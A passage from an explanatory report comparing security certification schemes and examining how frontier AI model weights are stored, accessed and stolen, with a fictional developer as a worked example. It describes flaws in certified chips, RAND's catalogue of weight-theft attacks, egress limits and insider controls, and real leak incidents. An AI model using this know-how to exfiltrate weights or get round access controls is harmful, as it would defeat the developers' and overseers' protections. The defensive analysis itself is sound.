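The definitions of the first two categories are broad. Storage includes a computer's memory and paper printouts, and processing includes opening or printing a file. If model weights were CUI, the server that decrypts them into memory would be a CUI Asset, even though the FIPS certificate for the key store does not cover it. Outside consultants and office buildings can count as Security Protection Assets. This category is included because an attacker who controls the firewall or reads its logs and passwords can more easily reach the drawings.

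The rules are weaker for the third and fourth categories. A Contractor Risk Managed Asset does not have to be separated from the systems that hold CUI, and if the company has documented it well, the assessor normally looks no further. Any limited check must not materially add to the length or cost of the assessment. A drawing copied to a sales laptop against the firm's own policy could therefore go unnoticed. The milling machine does hold drawings, but the assessor only reads the firm's description of how it manages the machine.

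Level 3 closes much of this gap. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 3* (2024) classifies systems that could handle CUI as CUI Assets, regardless of company policy. DIBCAC assesses specialized equipment against all the Level 3 requirements, and the contractor may put another device, such as a proxy, in front of a machine that cannot meet them on its own.

### Enclaves

Out-of-Scope Assets need no paperwork, so a contractor can save a great deal by keeping CUI in a small part of its systems, called an *enclave*. An enclave might have its own network segment, file storage and user accounts, with a firewall between it and the rest of the company. A Level 3 enclave can sit inside a larger Level 2 one, but a C3PAO must first have certified the Level 3 area at Level 2, with every gap closed.

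Staff can work in the enclave from an ordinary laptop. The laptop is an Out-of-Scope Asset if it shows only an image of a remote desktop and sends back only keystrokes and mouse movements. This keeps files off the laptop, but malware there could still capture the screen or record what the user types. That is a real weakness for drawings that fit on a screen. It would matter less for a file of several terabytes, though an attacker who takes over the session could still misuse whatever access the user has.

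The Department of Defense bases its case for enclaves on NIST SP 800-171, which lets an organization isolate CUI so that it need not raise security everywhere beyond what its work requires. The obvious attraction of an enclave is its lower cost. At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. The figure is a single quote from a contractor arguing for relief, but it shows why a small firm would want a small scope.

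An enclave works only if the data stays in it. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the same hearing that engineering drawings often cannot be split into sensitive and harmless parts, and that specialist subcontractors, such as heat treaters, need the drawings to do their work. Machinists also need printed copies on the shop floor. Other witnesses said some customers mark CUI so inconsistently that companies protect whole packages of documents for the sake of a few pages. MeriTalk reports that two witnesses proposed secure online environments where suppliers could use the data without building their own systems to store it.

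A contractor usually needs a new assessment of its enclave after a network expansion or a merger. It does not need one after adding a few computers inside the boundary under the existing plan, because the yearly affirmation covers that change.

### Outside companies and the cloud

Sensitive data often leaves the company that is responsible for it, and CMMC has rules for that too. It counts an outside company as an *external service provider* when CUI, or security data such as logs and passwords, resides on the provider's systems. What happens next depends on the service and the data:

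- A cloud provider that handles CUI must meet the requirements of the federal cloud program, FedRAMP, at its Moderate level or an equivalent.
- A cloud provider that handles only security data does not need FedRAMP, but its service falls within the contractor's own assessment.
- Any other provider that handles CUI, such as an IT support company that stores backups, faces assessment for the services it supplies, normally as part of the contractor's assessment.
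- Any other provider that handles only security data needs no assessment of its own, but its services are in the contractor's scope.

Agency workers who use only the contractor's own equipment and procedures need no separate assessment, but a central security team in another division of the same corporate group can count as external.

The provider and the contractor divide the requirements in a *customer responsibility matrix*. For example, a cloud provider might be responsible for locking the data center and the contractor for deciding who gets an account. The assessor checks that the contractor has documented its share of the requirements and meets them. At Level 3, the contractor must also produce evidence for any of the 24 additional requirements that it leaves to the cloud provider.

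Failing to check a provider can be expensive. According to Legal 500, the Justice Department alleged in the ILC case that the companies had kept engineering documents, some containing covered defense information, with a cloud provider for about twenty months without making sure that the provider's security was equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate.

### Reports and authorizations for a single service

Two other schemes make the boundary around a service explicit. SOC 2, which comes from the accounting profession, is a type of report that customers commonly request from software and cloud companies. The report gives an accountant's opinion, so "SOC 2 certified" is a misnomer. The company's management writes a *system description* covering the service, its infrastructure and software, and the people, procedures and data involved. An independent accounting firm then judges whether the description is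 fair and whether the controls meet published criteria. The security criteria are mandatory, while those for confidentiality, availability, privacy and processing integrity are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountants' tests and the exceptions they found.

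Companies often rely on suppliers, such as the cloud provider that hosts their software, and SOC 2 reports can treat these suppliers in two ways. Under the *inclusive method*, the description and the accountants' tests include the supplier's relevant controls. Under the much more common *carve-out method*, they exclude those controls. The description instead lists the controls that the company assumes its supplier has in place, and for the supplier's part, the accountants test only how the company monitors it. These assumptions are similar to those about the operational environment in a Common Criteria evaluation. To check them, a customer needs the supplier's own report, which may carve out suppliers in turn. The description also lists controls that customers must operate, such as removing their former employees from the service.

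FedRAMP is similar but stricter. An approval covers a particular cloud service, not everything the provider does. The provider draws an *authorization boundary* around the service's components and diagrams the data that crosses it. An independent assessor then tests the service against controls from the NIST catalogue. Under the rules most providers have used, there are 323 controls at the Moderate level and 410 at High. Unlike ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, FedRAMP requires a penetration test. The program has been piloting a faster, more automated route, so some of the details are changing.

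A provider that builds its service on another company's FedRAMP-authorized cloud inherits some of that company's controls, such as those for the data center, and leaves the underlying cloud outside its own boundary. The provider's corporate systems, including payroll and the office network, usually stay outside as well, as long as they hold no government data and do not help run or protect the service. The quality of the assessment therefore depends on whether the provider has found every system that does either. An administrator's laptop that can reach the production servers is an obvious example, but a build server shared by several products is easier to overlook.

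### What "organization-wide" usually means

An organization certificate can cover the whole organization. A twenty-person software company in one office has little reason to exclude anyone, and a small machine shop that uses drawings containing CUI throughout its premises may have to include everything under CMMC. Larger companies can usually limit certification to one part of the organization, and they have reason to. Under ISO/IEC 27001, more people in scope means more auditor-days, and under CMMC, every additional CUI Asset has to meet the full list of requirements. A large company that says it is "certified" usually means that one business unit, service or enclave is.

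An organization can choose a narrow scope in good faith, and an enclave with few people and few connections may be safer than a large company that meets the same requirements everywhere. But outsiders often cannot see what the scope includes. To find out, a customer has to ask for the certificate's full scope statement and Statement of Applicability, the system description in a SOC 2 report, or the FedRAMP boundary diagram. CMMC results go into a government database that the public cannot search, so a contractor's customers may have to rely on the contractor's own account of what the assessment covered.

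The schemes also differ in how they treat sensitive data that ends up outside the assessed scope. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company can keep its certificate for one product while another department holds a copy of the same data, provided its risk assessment accounts for the transfer. Under CMMC, a system becomes a CUI Asset as soon as it receives the copy, and the contractor has to protect that system accordingly, whether or not an assessor ever finds it.

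## Are certified products and certified organizations compromised less often?

No one seems to have compared how often attackers broke into certified products or companies with how often they broke into similar uncertified ones over the same years. Researchers have instead published flaws they found in certified products, statistics from matching certificates to public lists of flaws, and audits of whether companies follow the rules they promised to. This evidence covers products better than organizations, and little of it concerns actual thefts.

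### Three flaws in certified chips

Smart cards, passports and login devices contain chips designed mainly to use a private key without revealing it. Evaluators examine these chips more thoroughly than almost any other commercial product, but in three well-known cases researchers obtained the key.

The first case, ROCA, concerned RSA keys. An RSA public key contains a number $N$, the product of two secret primes $p$ and $q$, and anyone who finds the primes has the private key. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner institutions found that a software library on chips made by Infineon, a German manufacturer, picked only primes of the form

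$$p = k \cdot M + (65537^a \bmod M)$$

Here $M$ is the product of many small primes and is fixed for each key length, so only $k$ and $a$ are random. Because $M$ is nearly as large as $p$, the library chose from far fewer primes than it should have. An attacker can guess part of the pattern and calculate the rest of $p$ with a known method for factoring numbers when some information about a prime factor has leaked. The pattern also shows in the public key, since $N$ is congruent to a power of 65537 modulo $M$, so an attacker can identify the weak keys before spending money on breaking them.

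CRoCS, the university's cryptography laboratory, announced the flaw in its *Public disclosure*. It estimated that the computing time to break a 1024-bit key would cost $40 to $80, and a 2048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000. An attacker needs only the public key, not access to the card. The team had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought there might be a hundred or a thousand times as many.

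Some of the affected devices had FIPS 140-2 validation, and some had Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+. The flaw was inside the evaluated scope. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites two certificates for an Infineon chip that list the vulnerable version of the RSA library as an optional part of the product. Certified devices had contained the flaw since at least 2012, so it went unnoticed for about five years.

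Card makers that build on a certified chip rely on the chip's evaluation for part of their own, which makes such a flaw hard to trace. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that refer to them, though a reference does not prove that a product contains the flawed part. Estonia's national identity card used the flawed library on a different certified chip. An Austrian provider's warning went to all EU members in June 2017, but it named two other products. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with them. In November, anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reported that state officials had found no evidence of identity theft.

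The other two cases concern ECDSA, a widely used method of signing. For each signature, the card draws a fresh secret number $k$. From $k$ it derives a public value $r$ and then calculates

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r \cdot d) \bmod n$$

where $d$ is the private key, $h$ is a digest of the message and $n$ is a public constant. Only $k$ and $d$ are secret, so anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can solve for $d$. Partial knowledge can be enough too. If an attacker can tell which signatures used an unusually short $k$, a few thousand of them may reveal the key.

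Minerva, which the same university published in 2019, worked in this second way. The Athena IDProtect smart card took slightly less time to sign when $k$ was shorter. According to CRoCS's *Minerva*, the team recovered a key from 2,100 signatures in about half an hour, using an ordinary card reader and a laptop. Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2021) gives the card's Common Criteria grade as EAL4+. The card's cryptographic component also had a FIPS 140-2 validation.

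Neither scheme had tested for this flaw. The card's 2012 Common Criteria certificate excluded the ECDSA function from the security requirements. The function came from a cryptographic toolbox with its own certificate from 2009. The toolbox's Security Target listed a secure and a fast version of each operation, with a warning that the fast versions had no protection against attacks that measure power use and "must not be used for secure data." The card's developers had used the fast version. Under FIPS, the vendors claimed resistance to such attacks in their public documents, but the scheme did not require the laboratory to test that claim. The vulnerable function had been in a certified toolbox for about ten years and in a certified card for about seven. Each evaluator could say they had followed the rules, but a buyer who saw both certificates would have had good reason to expect safe signatures.

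The evaluators had no such defense in EUCLEAK (2024). NinjaLab, a French security company, extracted an ECDSA key from a YubiKey, a login device that contains an Infineon chip. The leak came from the calculation of $k^{-1}$, for which Infineon's library used a form of Euclid's algorithm whose running time depends on the secret value. A probe held close to the opened device can pick up the differences in its electromagnetic emissions. The attacker needs the device itself, laboratory equipment and considerable skill.

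A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *yubikey side channel attack* (2024) quotes NinjaLab's estimate that the chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, and nearly 30 rounds of certificate maintenance, without evaluators finding the flaw. All the evaluations used one of the two highest grades of vulnerability analysis. The top grade is meant to cover attacks by experts with laboratory equipment, so evaluators were supposed to try this sort of attack, yet the flaw went unnoticed for some 14 years.

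University researchers had also missed the flaw behind EUCLEAK. The Minerva team tested a card with Infineon's SLE78 chip and deemed it secure, but EUCLEAK later broke that chip. The team had looked for a different leak and warned that its tests might not be exhaustive.

Three cases known because something went wrong cannot show how often certified chips fail. The Minerva tests are slightly better evidence, because the team also reported the products that passed. In *Minerva*, Jancar reports that five of 13 software libraries and one of eight smart-card models leaked. Cards often go through Common Criteria evaluation and general-purpose libraries seldom do, so the difference is consistent with certified products leaking less often. But eight cards is a very small sample, and card makers have defended against timing attacks for longer, with or without certificates.

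### Matching certificates to known flaws

Janovsky and colleagues tried to use statistics instead of individual cases. Their project, sec-certs, collects Common Criteria and FIPS 140 documents, but its vulnerability analysis covers only Common Criteria. Their software compared the titles of 5,356 active and archived certificates with the product names in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of publicly reported flaws. It accepted a match only if the vendor was identical, the version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89 percent were correct.

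The software linked 362 certificates, or about 7 percent, to at least one known flaw. That is far too low to use as a failure rate, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product name in the database. More than half of those 684 had a known flaw, but that share is probably too high, since products are often added to the database because someone has reported a flaw in them. The true share could be almost anywhere between the two.

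The project found only two distinct flaws in certified smart cards, ROCA and one that affected Google's Titan login key. Janovsky and colleagues think this is because the industry usually reports its flaws outside the database, and they left smart cards out of the rest of the analysis.

For the remaining products, 41 percent of the flaws became public before the certification date and 59 percent after it. The vendor may have patched a flaw from the first group before certification, but the public documents usually do not show whether it did. The most common weaknesses were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, followed by poor checking of inputs and leaks of sensitive information. The ranking resembled one that other researchers had compiled for open-source software, most of which has never been through a security evaluation.

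The project then tested whether products that underwent stricter evaluation had fewer or milder flaws, using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when two things are unrelated. The correlation between assurance level and number of flaws was −0.02, which is effectively zero. The average severity of the flaws had a correlation of −0.28 with assurance level and −0.34 with the grade of the vulnerability analysis, so more thoroughly evaluated products tended to have somewhat less severe known flaws.

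Janovsky and colleagues call this a strong relationship, but a coefficient of that size leaves most of the variation unexplained. Vendors also tend to seek the higher levels for small, simple products, which might have milder flaws anyway. The analysis covered only certified products that had undergone different amounts of evaluation, so its figures cannot be used to compare certified products with uncertified ones.

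An older comparison is often more favorable to the schemes. Kaluvuri and colleagues found known flaws in 85 percent of EAL4+ certified databases whose certificates were not under maintenance, and in 25 percent of those whose certificates were. The sample was small, and they did not claim that the flaws lay in the certified configurations. Vendors that pay for maintenance may also be more diligent.

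A maintenance update does not always remove the flaw. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates that followed the publication of a vulnerability. In one, the vendor left the vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Another fixed three flaws about three years after certification, though all three were public before the product was certified. In several, the vendor argued that the flaw lay outside the Target of Evaluation, although such a flaw may still affect customers. These vendors gave their reasons in reports that the scheme does not publish.

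### What little is known about organizations

Most research on ISO/IEC 27001 has studied financial performance, such as whether certified firms go on to have higher profits, productivity or sales, and whether share prices rise when a company announces its certificate. These studies are easy to do because listed companies publish the figures. But a firm may sell more after certification because some customers refuse to buy without a certificate, even if certification has no effect on break-ins. Surveys in which security managers rate the benefits are also weak evidence, because the same managers often chose to seek the certificate.

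Studies that compare incidents at certified firms and similar uncertified firms are very hard to find because the data are difficult to collect and interpret. Companies do not have to disclose most incidents. When a certified company does disclose one, a researcher has to find out whether the affected system was within the scope the company chose for its certificate. A firm that has improved its logging to satisfy an auditor will also notice intrusions it used to miss, so its incident count could rise even as its security improves.

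There is at least evidence of whether defense contractors followed the rules. In July 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general published an audit of how contractors protected CUI on their own networks. The auditors visited about ten companies and found that they did not consistently meet NIST SP 800-171, although they had promised to in their contracts. Problems included missing multi-factor login, weak passwords, unfixed known vulnerabilities, and unprotected CUI on removable media. The auditors also faulted the Pentagon's contracting offices for having no process to check a contractor's networks before awarding a contract.

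The sample was small and not random, so the audit does not show what share of all contractors fell short. The auditors also did not compare how often attackers had broken into compliant and noncompliant networks. The contractors had promised to comply but held no CMMC certificates, because CMMC did not yet exist. The result is a good reason to distrust unverified declarations, and it helped make the case for CMMC, but it does not show whether outside assessment would have prevented any thefts.

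Breaches at companies that had passed an outside assessment are easy to find, but the scope of the assessment is seldom public. It is known in the case of Target, a US retailer from which criminals stole about 40 million card numbers in late 2013. Its chief executive said that the company had been certified that September, about two months earlier, under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. The standard applies wherever card data goes, so it covered the checkout terminals on which the thieves installed their software. They had first entered the network with a refrigeration contractor's login.

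Some PCI DSS certificates probably should not have been issued. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report on security rules in several US industries, cites tests of the scanning tools that assessors use to check compliance. Some scanners repeatedly missed known vulnerabilities, and as a result companies with serious unresolved weaknesses received certificates. The problem was the tools rather than the scope of the standard.

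At Okta, the scope boundary seems to have mattered more. Okta runs login services for other companies and held both an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and FedRAMP authorizations when an intruder got into its customer support system in 2023. The intruder used a service account whose password an employee had apparently saved to a personal Google account on a work laptop. Okta said the intruder viewed files belonging to 134 customers and used stolen session tokens to take over the sessions of five of them. The intruder also obtained contact details for nearly all of Okta's support users. According to Okta, customers in its FedRAMP High and sensitive military environments were not affected because those environments had a separate support system.

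This supports a strict boundary, since the separation kept one group of customers out of the breach. It less clearly supports the assessment, because the intruder may never have tried the other support system, and Okta's account doesn't indicate whether that system would have withstood an attack.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of certification can fairly object that a list of failures proves little, because the firms and products that get certificates already differ from the rest. Criminals have more reason to attack a payment processor than a bakery, and researchers have more reason to spend months on a chip used in millions of passports than on one that few people use. Certified products may therefore have more known flaws because more people look for them.

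That argument also weakens the evidence in favor of certificates. A company that volunteers for an audit may already have been careful, in which case it would have had fewer breaches without the certificate too. Researchers could get around this problem by studying companies that had no choice, such as contractors whose customers began to demand an outside assessment. The planned phases of CMMC might have allowed this comparison, with some contractors facing outside assessors while others still assessed themselves. It would have been imperfect, because the Pentagon meant to send assessors to the more sensitive contracts first. The suspension has also delayed it.

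Defenders also point out that nobody keeps a tally of breaches at companies without certificates. Reporters will mention that a breached company was certified, because that makes a better story, but they rarely note that a company had no certificate. Similarly, the five leaky software libraries in the Minerva results drew much less attention as assurance failures than the one leaky card, since nobody had promised that the libraries were safe.

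Their best argument is that evaluation removes flaws before the product goes on sale. If an evaluator finds a way to extract a key, the vendor fixes the flaw and the public never hears of it. NinjaLab's estimate includes about 80 evaluations that missed one flaw, but not the flaws those evaluations caught, which could be many. Laboratories keep their test results confidential, and Janovsky and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot repeat the tests or see which tools the laboratory used. Publishing even the number of flaws that vendors had to fix during evaluation would make the schemes much easier to defend.

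Another common but weaker reply from a scheme's supporters is that the breached company must have fallen out of compliance since its assessment. A senior Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached company had been found compliant with PCI DSS at the time of its breach. This explanation may often be true, because companies do let their controls lapse. But investigators who search a network after a successful attack will nearly always find some unmet requirement, and if that is enough to excuse the scheme, almost no breach could count as evidence against it.

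Mitch and colleagues faced the same lack of data when they compared the US rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records, card payments and government contractors to find lessons for AI security. They could not draw firm conclusions about which approach gives the best security because so little is public about the security performance of the organizations involved. They did identify features that go with better compliance, such as clear requirements, enough auditors and penalties that people take seriously. For example, the number of investigators enforcing the health privacy law fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while reported incidents rose substantially.

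The RAND comparison also left out ISO/IEC 27001, Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3, so it does not rank product schemes against organization schemes. Ranking them would require incident reports that record which systems the attackers reached, whether a certificate covered those systems, and how many similar systems, certified or not, were not compromised in the same period.

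## Where are model weights kept, and who can reach them?

Whether a certificate covers a theft of model weights depends on where the weights are, and a developer usually keeps them in several places at once. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research on the trained model, use by the developer's own staff, the public service customers use over the internet, and installations that another organization runs for itself. Each setting has its own machines and its own group of people who can reach them.

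### Training and storage

During training, the weights are in the memory of thousands of AI chips, which adjust them for weeks or months. At that scale chips break down often, so the training software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a snapshot of the weights from which the run can resume. A long run can leave many checkpoints behind. The developer has little further use for most of them and may forget they exist, but the last few may be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model.

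RAND says security teams overlook extra copies of weights, such as leftover checkpoints, backups, and copies that researchers make for an experiment and mean to delete. Its examples come from outside AI. Attackers exploited backups of user data that Uber kept in a less secure environment than its live systems. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held the personal records of 17.5 million people.

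RAND's SL2 benchmark allows untracked copies on the company's network if the company either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the weights are in a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service, and researchers cannot make another copy on their own. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, such as one for a new data center. The developer does not use the machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys for less secure work, or share them with other organizations the way cloud customers usually share machines. These are recommendations, so they do not show how many copies developers keep.

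### Researchers and other staff

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a developer cannot secure its weights without cutting the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The SL3 benchmark sets the numbers at 20 people who can copy the weights, 50 who can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 who can run their own code on them with limited output.

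Most research does not require the file itself, and RAND suggests three ways to provide the copy-resistant access that its SL3 benchmark calls for:

- The security team approves a small set of functions. To fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further for some purpose, a researcher sends inputs to one function and corrections to another, and the weights stay on the server. The team has to review each function, because one that never copies the weights directly can still give them away over many uses.
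- The researcher runs any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends back only a small amount of data.
- The researcher works without limits in a room whose computers have no outside connections, and guards make sure that no storage device goes in or out.

The data limit works because the file is so large. One of RAND's examples is a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher. At that rate, one researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model. A thief might settle for a compressed version or part of the model, so RAND advises developers to assume that the file is at least ten times smaller than it is, which cuts the time to about eight years. An attacker who controlled 50 researchers' accounts would need only two months. The limit therefore protects the weights only if the developer also caps the number of accounts and notices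 when many of them use up their quotas at once.

In 2024, many existing workflows met none of these conditions. According to RAND, popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) need full access to the weights. A developer that adopted SL3 would therefore have to change how some of its researchers work, which helps to explain why the experts disagreed.

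Some staff outside research also have access. Experts told RAND that even in companies with several layers of defense, a few people in operations or the legal department may hold "break glass" access for emergencies or legal compliance, sometimes to every encryption key. RAND was particularly worried about this group because emergency access bypasses many of the normal controls and some of the people who have it know little about technology.

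### The servers that answer customers

The servers that answer customers' requests hold decrypted weights in memory, and a busy service runs many copies of the model. The developer cannot put these servers on an isolated network, because customers have to reach them.

Software for running AI models also tends to be less secure than other business software. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a 2024 interview by 80,000 Hours, the RAND report's lead author called machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure". He said that the low-level software on AI chips usually goes unaudited, and that some widely used tools come with documentation warning against their use in secure settings. He blamed the rush to market. Some of these tools have probably improved since the interview.

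RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the most promising next step for protecting weights in use was *confidential computing*, in which the processor shields data from the rest of the machine while working on it. RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

### Copies that other organizations run

Many companies would rather buy access to a model from the cloud provider that already stores their data. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from many developers through Amazon Bedrock. According to *Data protection*, a page of the Bedrock manual, there is one "Model Deployment Account" per model developer in each AWS Region (a geographic group of data centers). The Bedrock team at AWS owns and operates these accounts. When a developer delivers a model, Bedrock copies the developer's software for running and training it into these accounts,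 which the developer cannot access.

The page does not mention weights by name, but a model cannot run without them, so AWS must hold a copy. If a developer sells its model in ten Regions, AWS could hold ten copies, each in a separate account that it runs. AWS presents this arrangement as protection for customers, because a developer that cannot enter the accounts cannot read customers' prompts or Bedrock's logs. This also means the developer cannot use those logs to see who has accessed its weights, and has to rely on what AWS agrees to tell it. Other cloud providers may arrange this differently.

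These accounts also serve models whose weights are not public. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic among those whose customer traffic AWS may store for up to 30 days to look for misuse. Customers can also customize a model, and AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains that they can have the resulting version encrypted under their own key. Bedrock then receives permission to use that key to create and decrypt data keys, much as the server did in the example of the hardware security module, so the customer's key does not prevent Bedrock from accessing the model.

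RAND's SL3 benchmark allows a developer to keep weights with a cloud provider if they are on a network reserved for sensitive data and no third-party service can access them. A developer that rents servers and controls them itself could meet both conditions, but the second seems harder to meet if a partner runs the accounts and serves the model.

When a customer installs the model at its own site, the developer has even less control, because the customer's administrators run the hardware. The developer depends on the contract and on any protection it can build into the machines.

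Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, often need only the access a customer has, perhaps with some safeguards turned off. Tests that retrain the model or study its internal workings may require the weights, either on the developer's systems or as a copy on the evaluator's. Security testers can also get close to the weights. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, developers hire an elite outside team to attack their systems and give it the system design, the code and employee credentials. Such a team can find weaknesses that an audit of documents would miss, but the developer has to trust another group of outsiders while it works.

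### Nine categories of attack

RAND sorted its 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories.

| Category | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 |
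| Unauthorized physical access to systems | 7 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery or extortion of staff | 5 |

Unauthorized code, credentials, access control and bypasses are routine concerns in computer security, and RAND's experts gave fairly similar answers about them. These make up only 15 of the 38 attacks. The experts disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and most said they were very unsure about the AI-specific attacks. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for attackers at OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans for criminals could leave them out of its defenses.

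RAND stresses that strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. Its main advice is therefore to reduce the number of copies of the weights, and then to narrow the ways anyone can use the remaining copies, because both steps help however an attacker gets in.

RAND's third main recommendation is to guard against insiders, which also helps against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. At SL3, the developer checks the background of every employee and extensively screens those with access to the weights every six months. It tells staff that it monitors what they do with the weights, requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and makes it easy to report suspicious behavior. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report that found people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of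 cases where an employee was convicted of taking data out. The figure covers only employees who were caught, and they may have been less careful than others.

### What developers have published

In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the security measures it had adopted for ASL-3, a level in its own safety policy that differs from RAND's SL3. It reported more than 100 new controls, two of which deal directly with access to the weights and their movement.

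Under *two-party control*, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. An attacker who takes over one employee's account still needs that approval. The permission expires after a limited period.

The second is a limit on *egress bandwidth*, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic hopes eventually to make the limit so low that even an intruder who has compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed. In 2025, it called these controls preliminary and said that it had already had to learn how data flows out of its systems in order to use them. It also said that it might one day have to move weights to networks with no outside connection. RAND's experts had disagreed heatedly about this kind of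 limit, with some considering it extremely useful and not very inconvenient, and others ineffective and very disruptive. Anthropic did not state the limit or the number of employees who can request access, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take, though they can for RAND's quota.

Anthropic also requires partners that run its models to adopt equivalent controls. Its list includes multi-factor login, code review by several people, protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration tests, but not an outside assessment.

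The ASL-3 standard does not cover some attackers, including sophisticated insiders and state programs that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access, while a basic insider has no access to them. The standard therefore does not cover the employees who go through two-party control, though that control should make theft harder for them, and Anthropic said it was working on stronger protection. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders with real access, so the two levels differ most in how they treat the people closest to the weights.

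OpenAI took similar steps, according to press reports in July 2025. It began blocking unapproved connections from its network to the internet and moved some of its technology to offline computers.

### Leaks and break-ins so far

Neither of the two best-known leaks of model weights required a break-in. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely", as Nevo put it to 80,000 Hours, and someone posted them online before Meta's planned public release. In 2024, a model from the French company Mistral, similar to one it sold commercially, appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive said that the company had distributed the model fairly openly to clients, and that an "overenthusiastic employee" of one of them had uploaded it. Nevo did not regard either leak as the kind of theft that RAND's report covers, since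 neither company had guarded the weights closely. But a customer's employee can publish a model that the developer has handed over, as happened with Mistral.

Other incidents at AI developers involved secrets other than model weights. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from an employee forum, but reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Also in 2023, Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through a link with overly broad permissions. RAND's account of the data lists passwords, keys, backups of employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages, but no weights. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software of Google's AI data centers to a personal account.

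A case in April 2026 came closer to a leading model. Anthropic had announced a limited test release of Claude Mythos, which it considered capable of dangerous cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since, though not for hacking. According to Fortune (2026), one member was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one, and the group guessed the model's location from information about the company's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training services. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

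The account comes mainly from one unnamed source, although Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the breach may have exposed several of Anthropic's other models. The reports describe people using Mythos, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access once it found them. But the group got in through a contractor's access and a leak at a supplier, and a certificate covering only Anthropic's own offices and servers would probably have provided little assurance about either.

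This list is incomplete, and the public record probably underrepresents skilled attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief who wanted to use stolen weights secretly would also have no reason to post them on a public site such as Hugging Face.

### An invented developer with one model in six places

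Larkfield is a fictional AI developer with 400 employees, and all the details in the table are invented. Its only model has 500 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the full file takes up 1 terabyte. A compressed version, at half a byte per weight, takes up 250 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop.

| Place | What is there | Who runs the machines | Who can reach the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
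| Training cluster | The full model, in the memory of several thousand chips | Larkfield, in a rented data center | 40 training engineers |
| Checkpoint store | 60 encrypted checkpoints, including the finished model, with the master key in a validated hardware security module | Larkfield | 12 storage administrators, and any server with a valid login to the module |
| Own inference fleet | Many readable copies in memory | Larkfield, in two data centers | 25 operations engineers; customers can only send prompts |
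| Partner's cloud | One copy in each of three regions | The cloud partner | The partner's service team; no one at Larkfield |
| Research laptops | Compressed copies on two laptops, left over from an experiment | The two researchers | The researchers, and anyone who takes over or steals a laptop |
| Outside evaluator's machine | One full copy, which the evaluator has agreed to delete after 60 days | A testing organization with 30 employees | Four of its staff and its IT supplier |

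Larkfield's policy forbids weights on laptops, and its security team believes everyone follows it. The team's register of copies lists the other five places.

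## Could certifying products protect model weights?

A laboratory can certify a product only if the vendor can define its boundary and state what it must withstand. At Larkfield, the plausible things to certify range from the model file to a complete server.

### The model, the key store and the network encryptor

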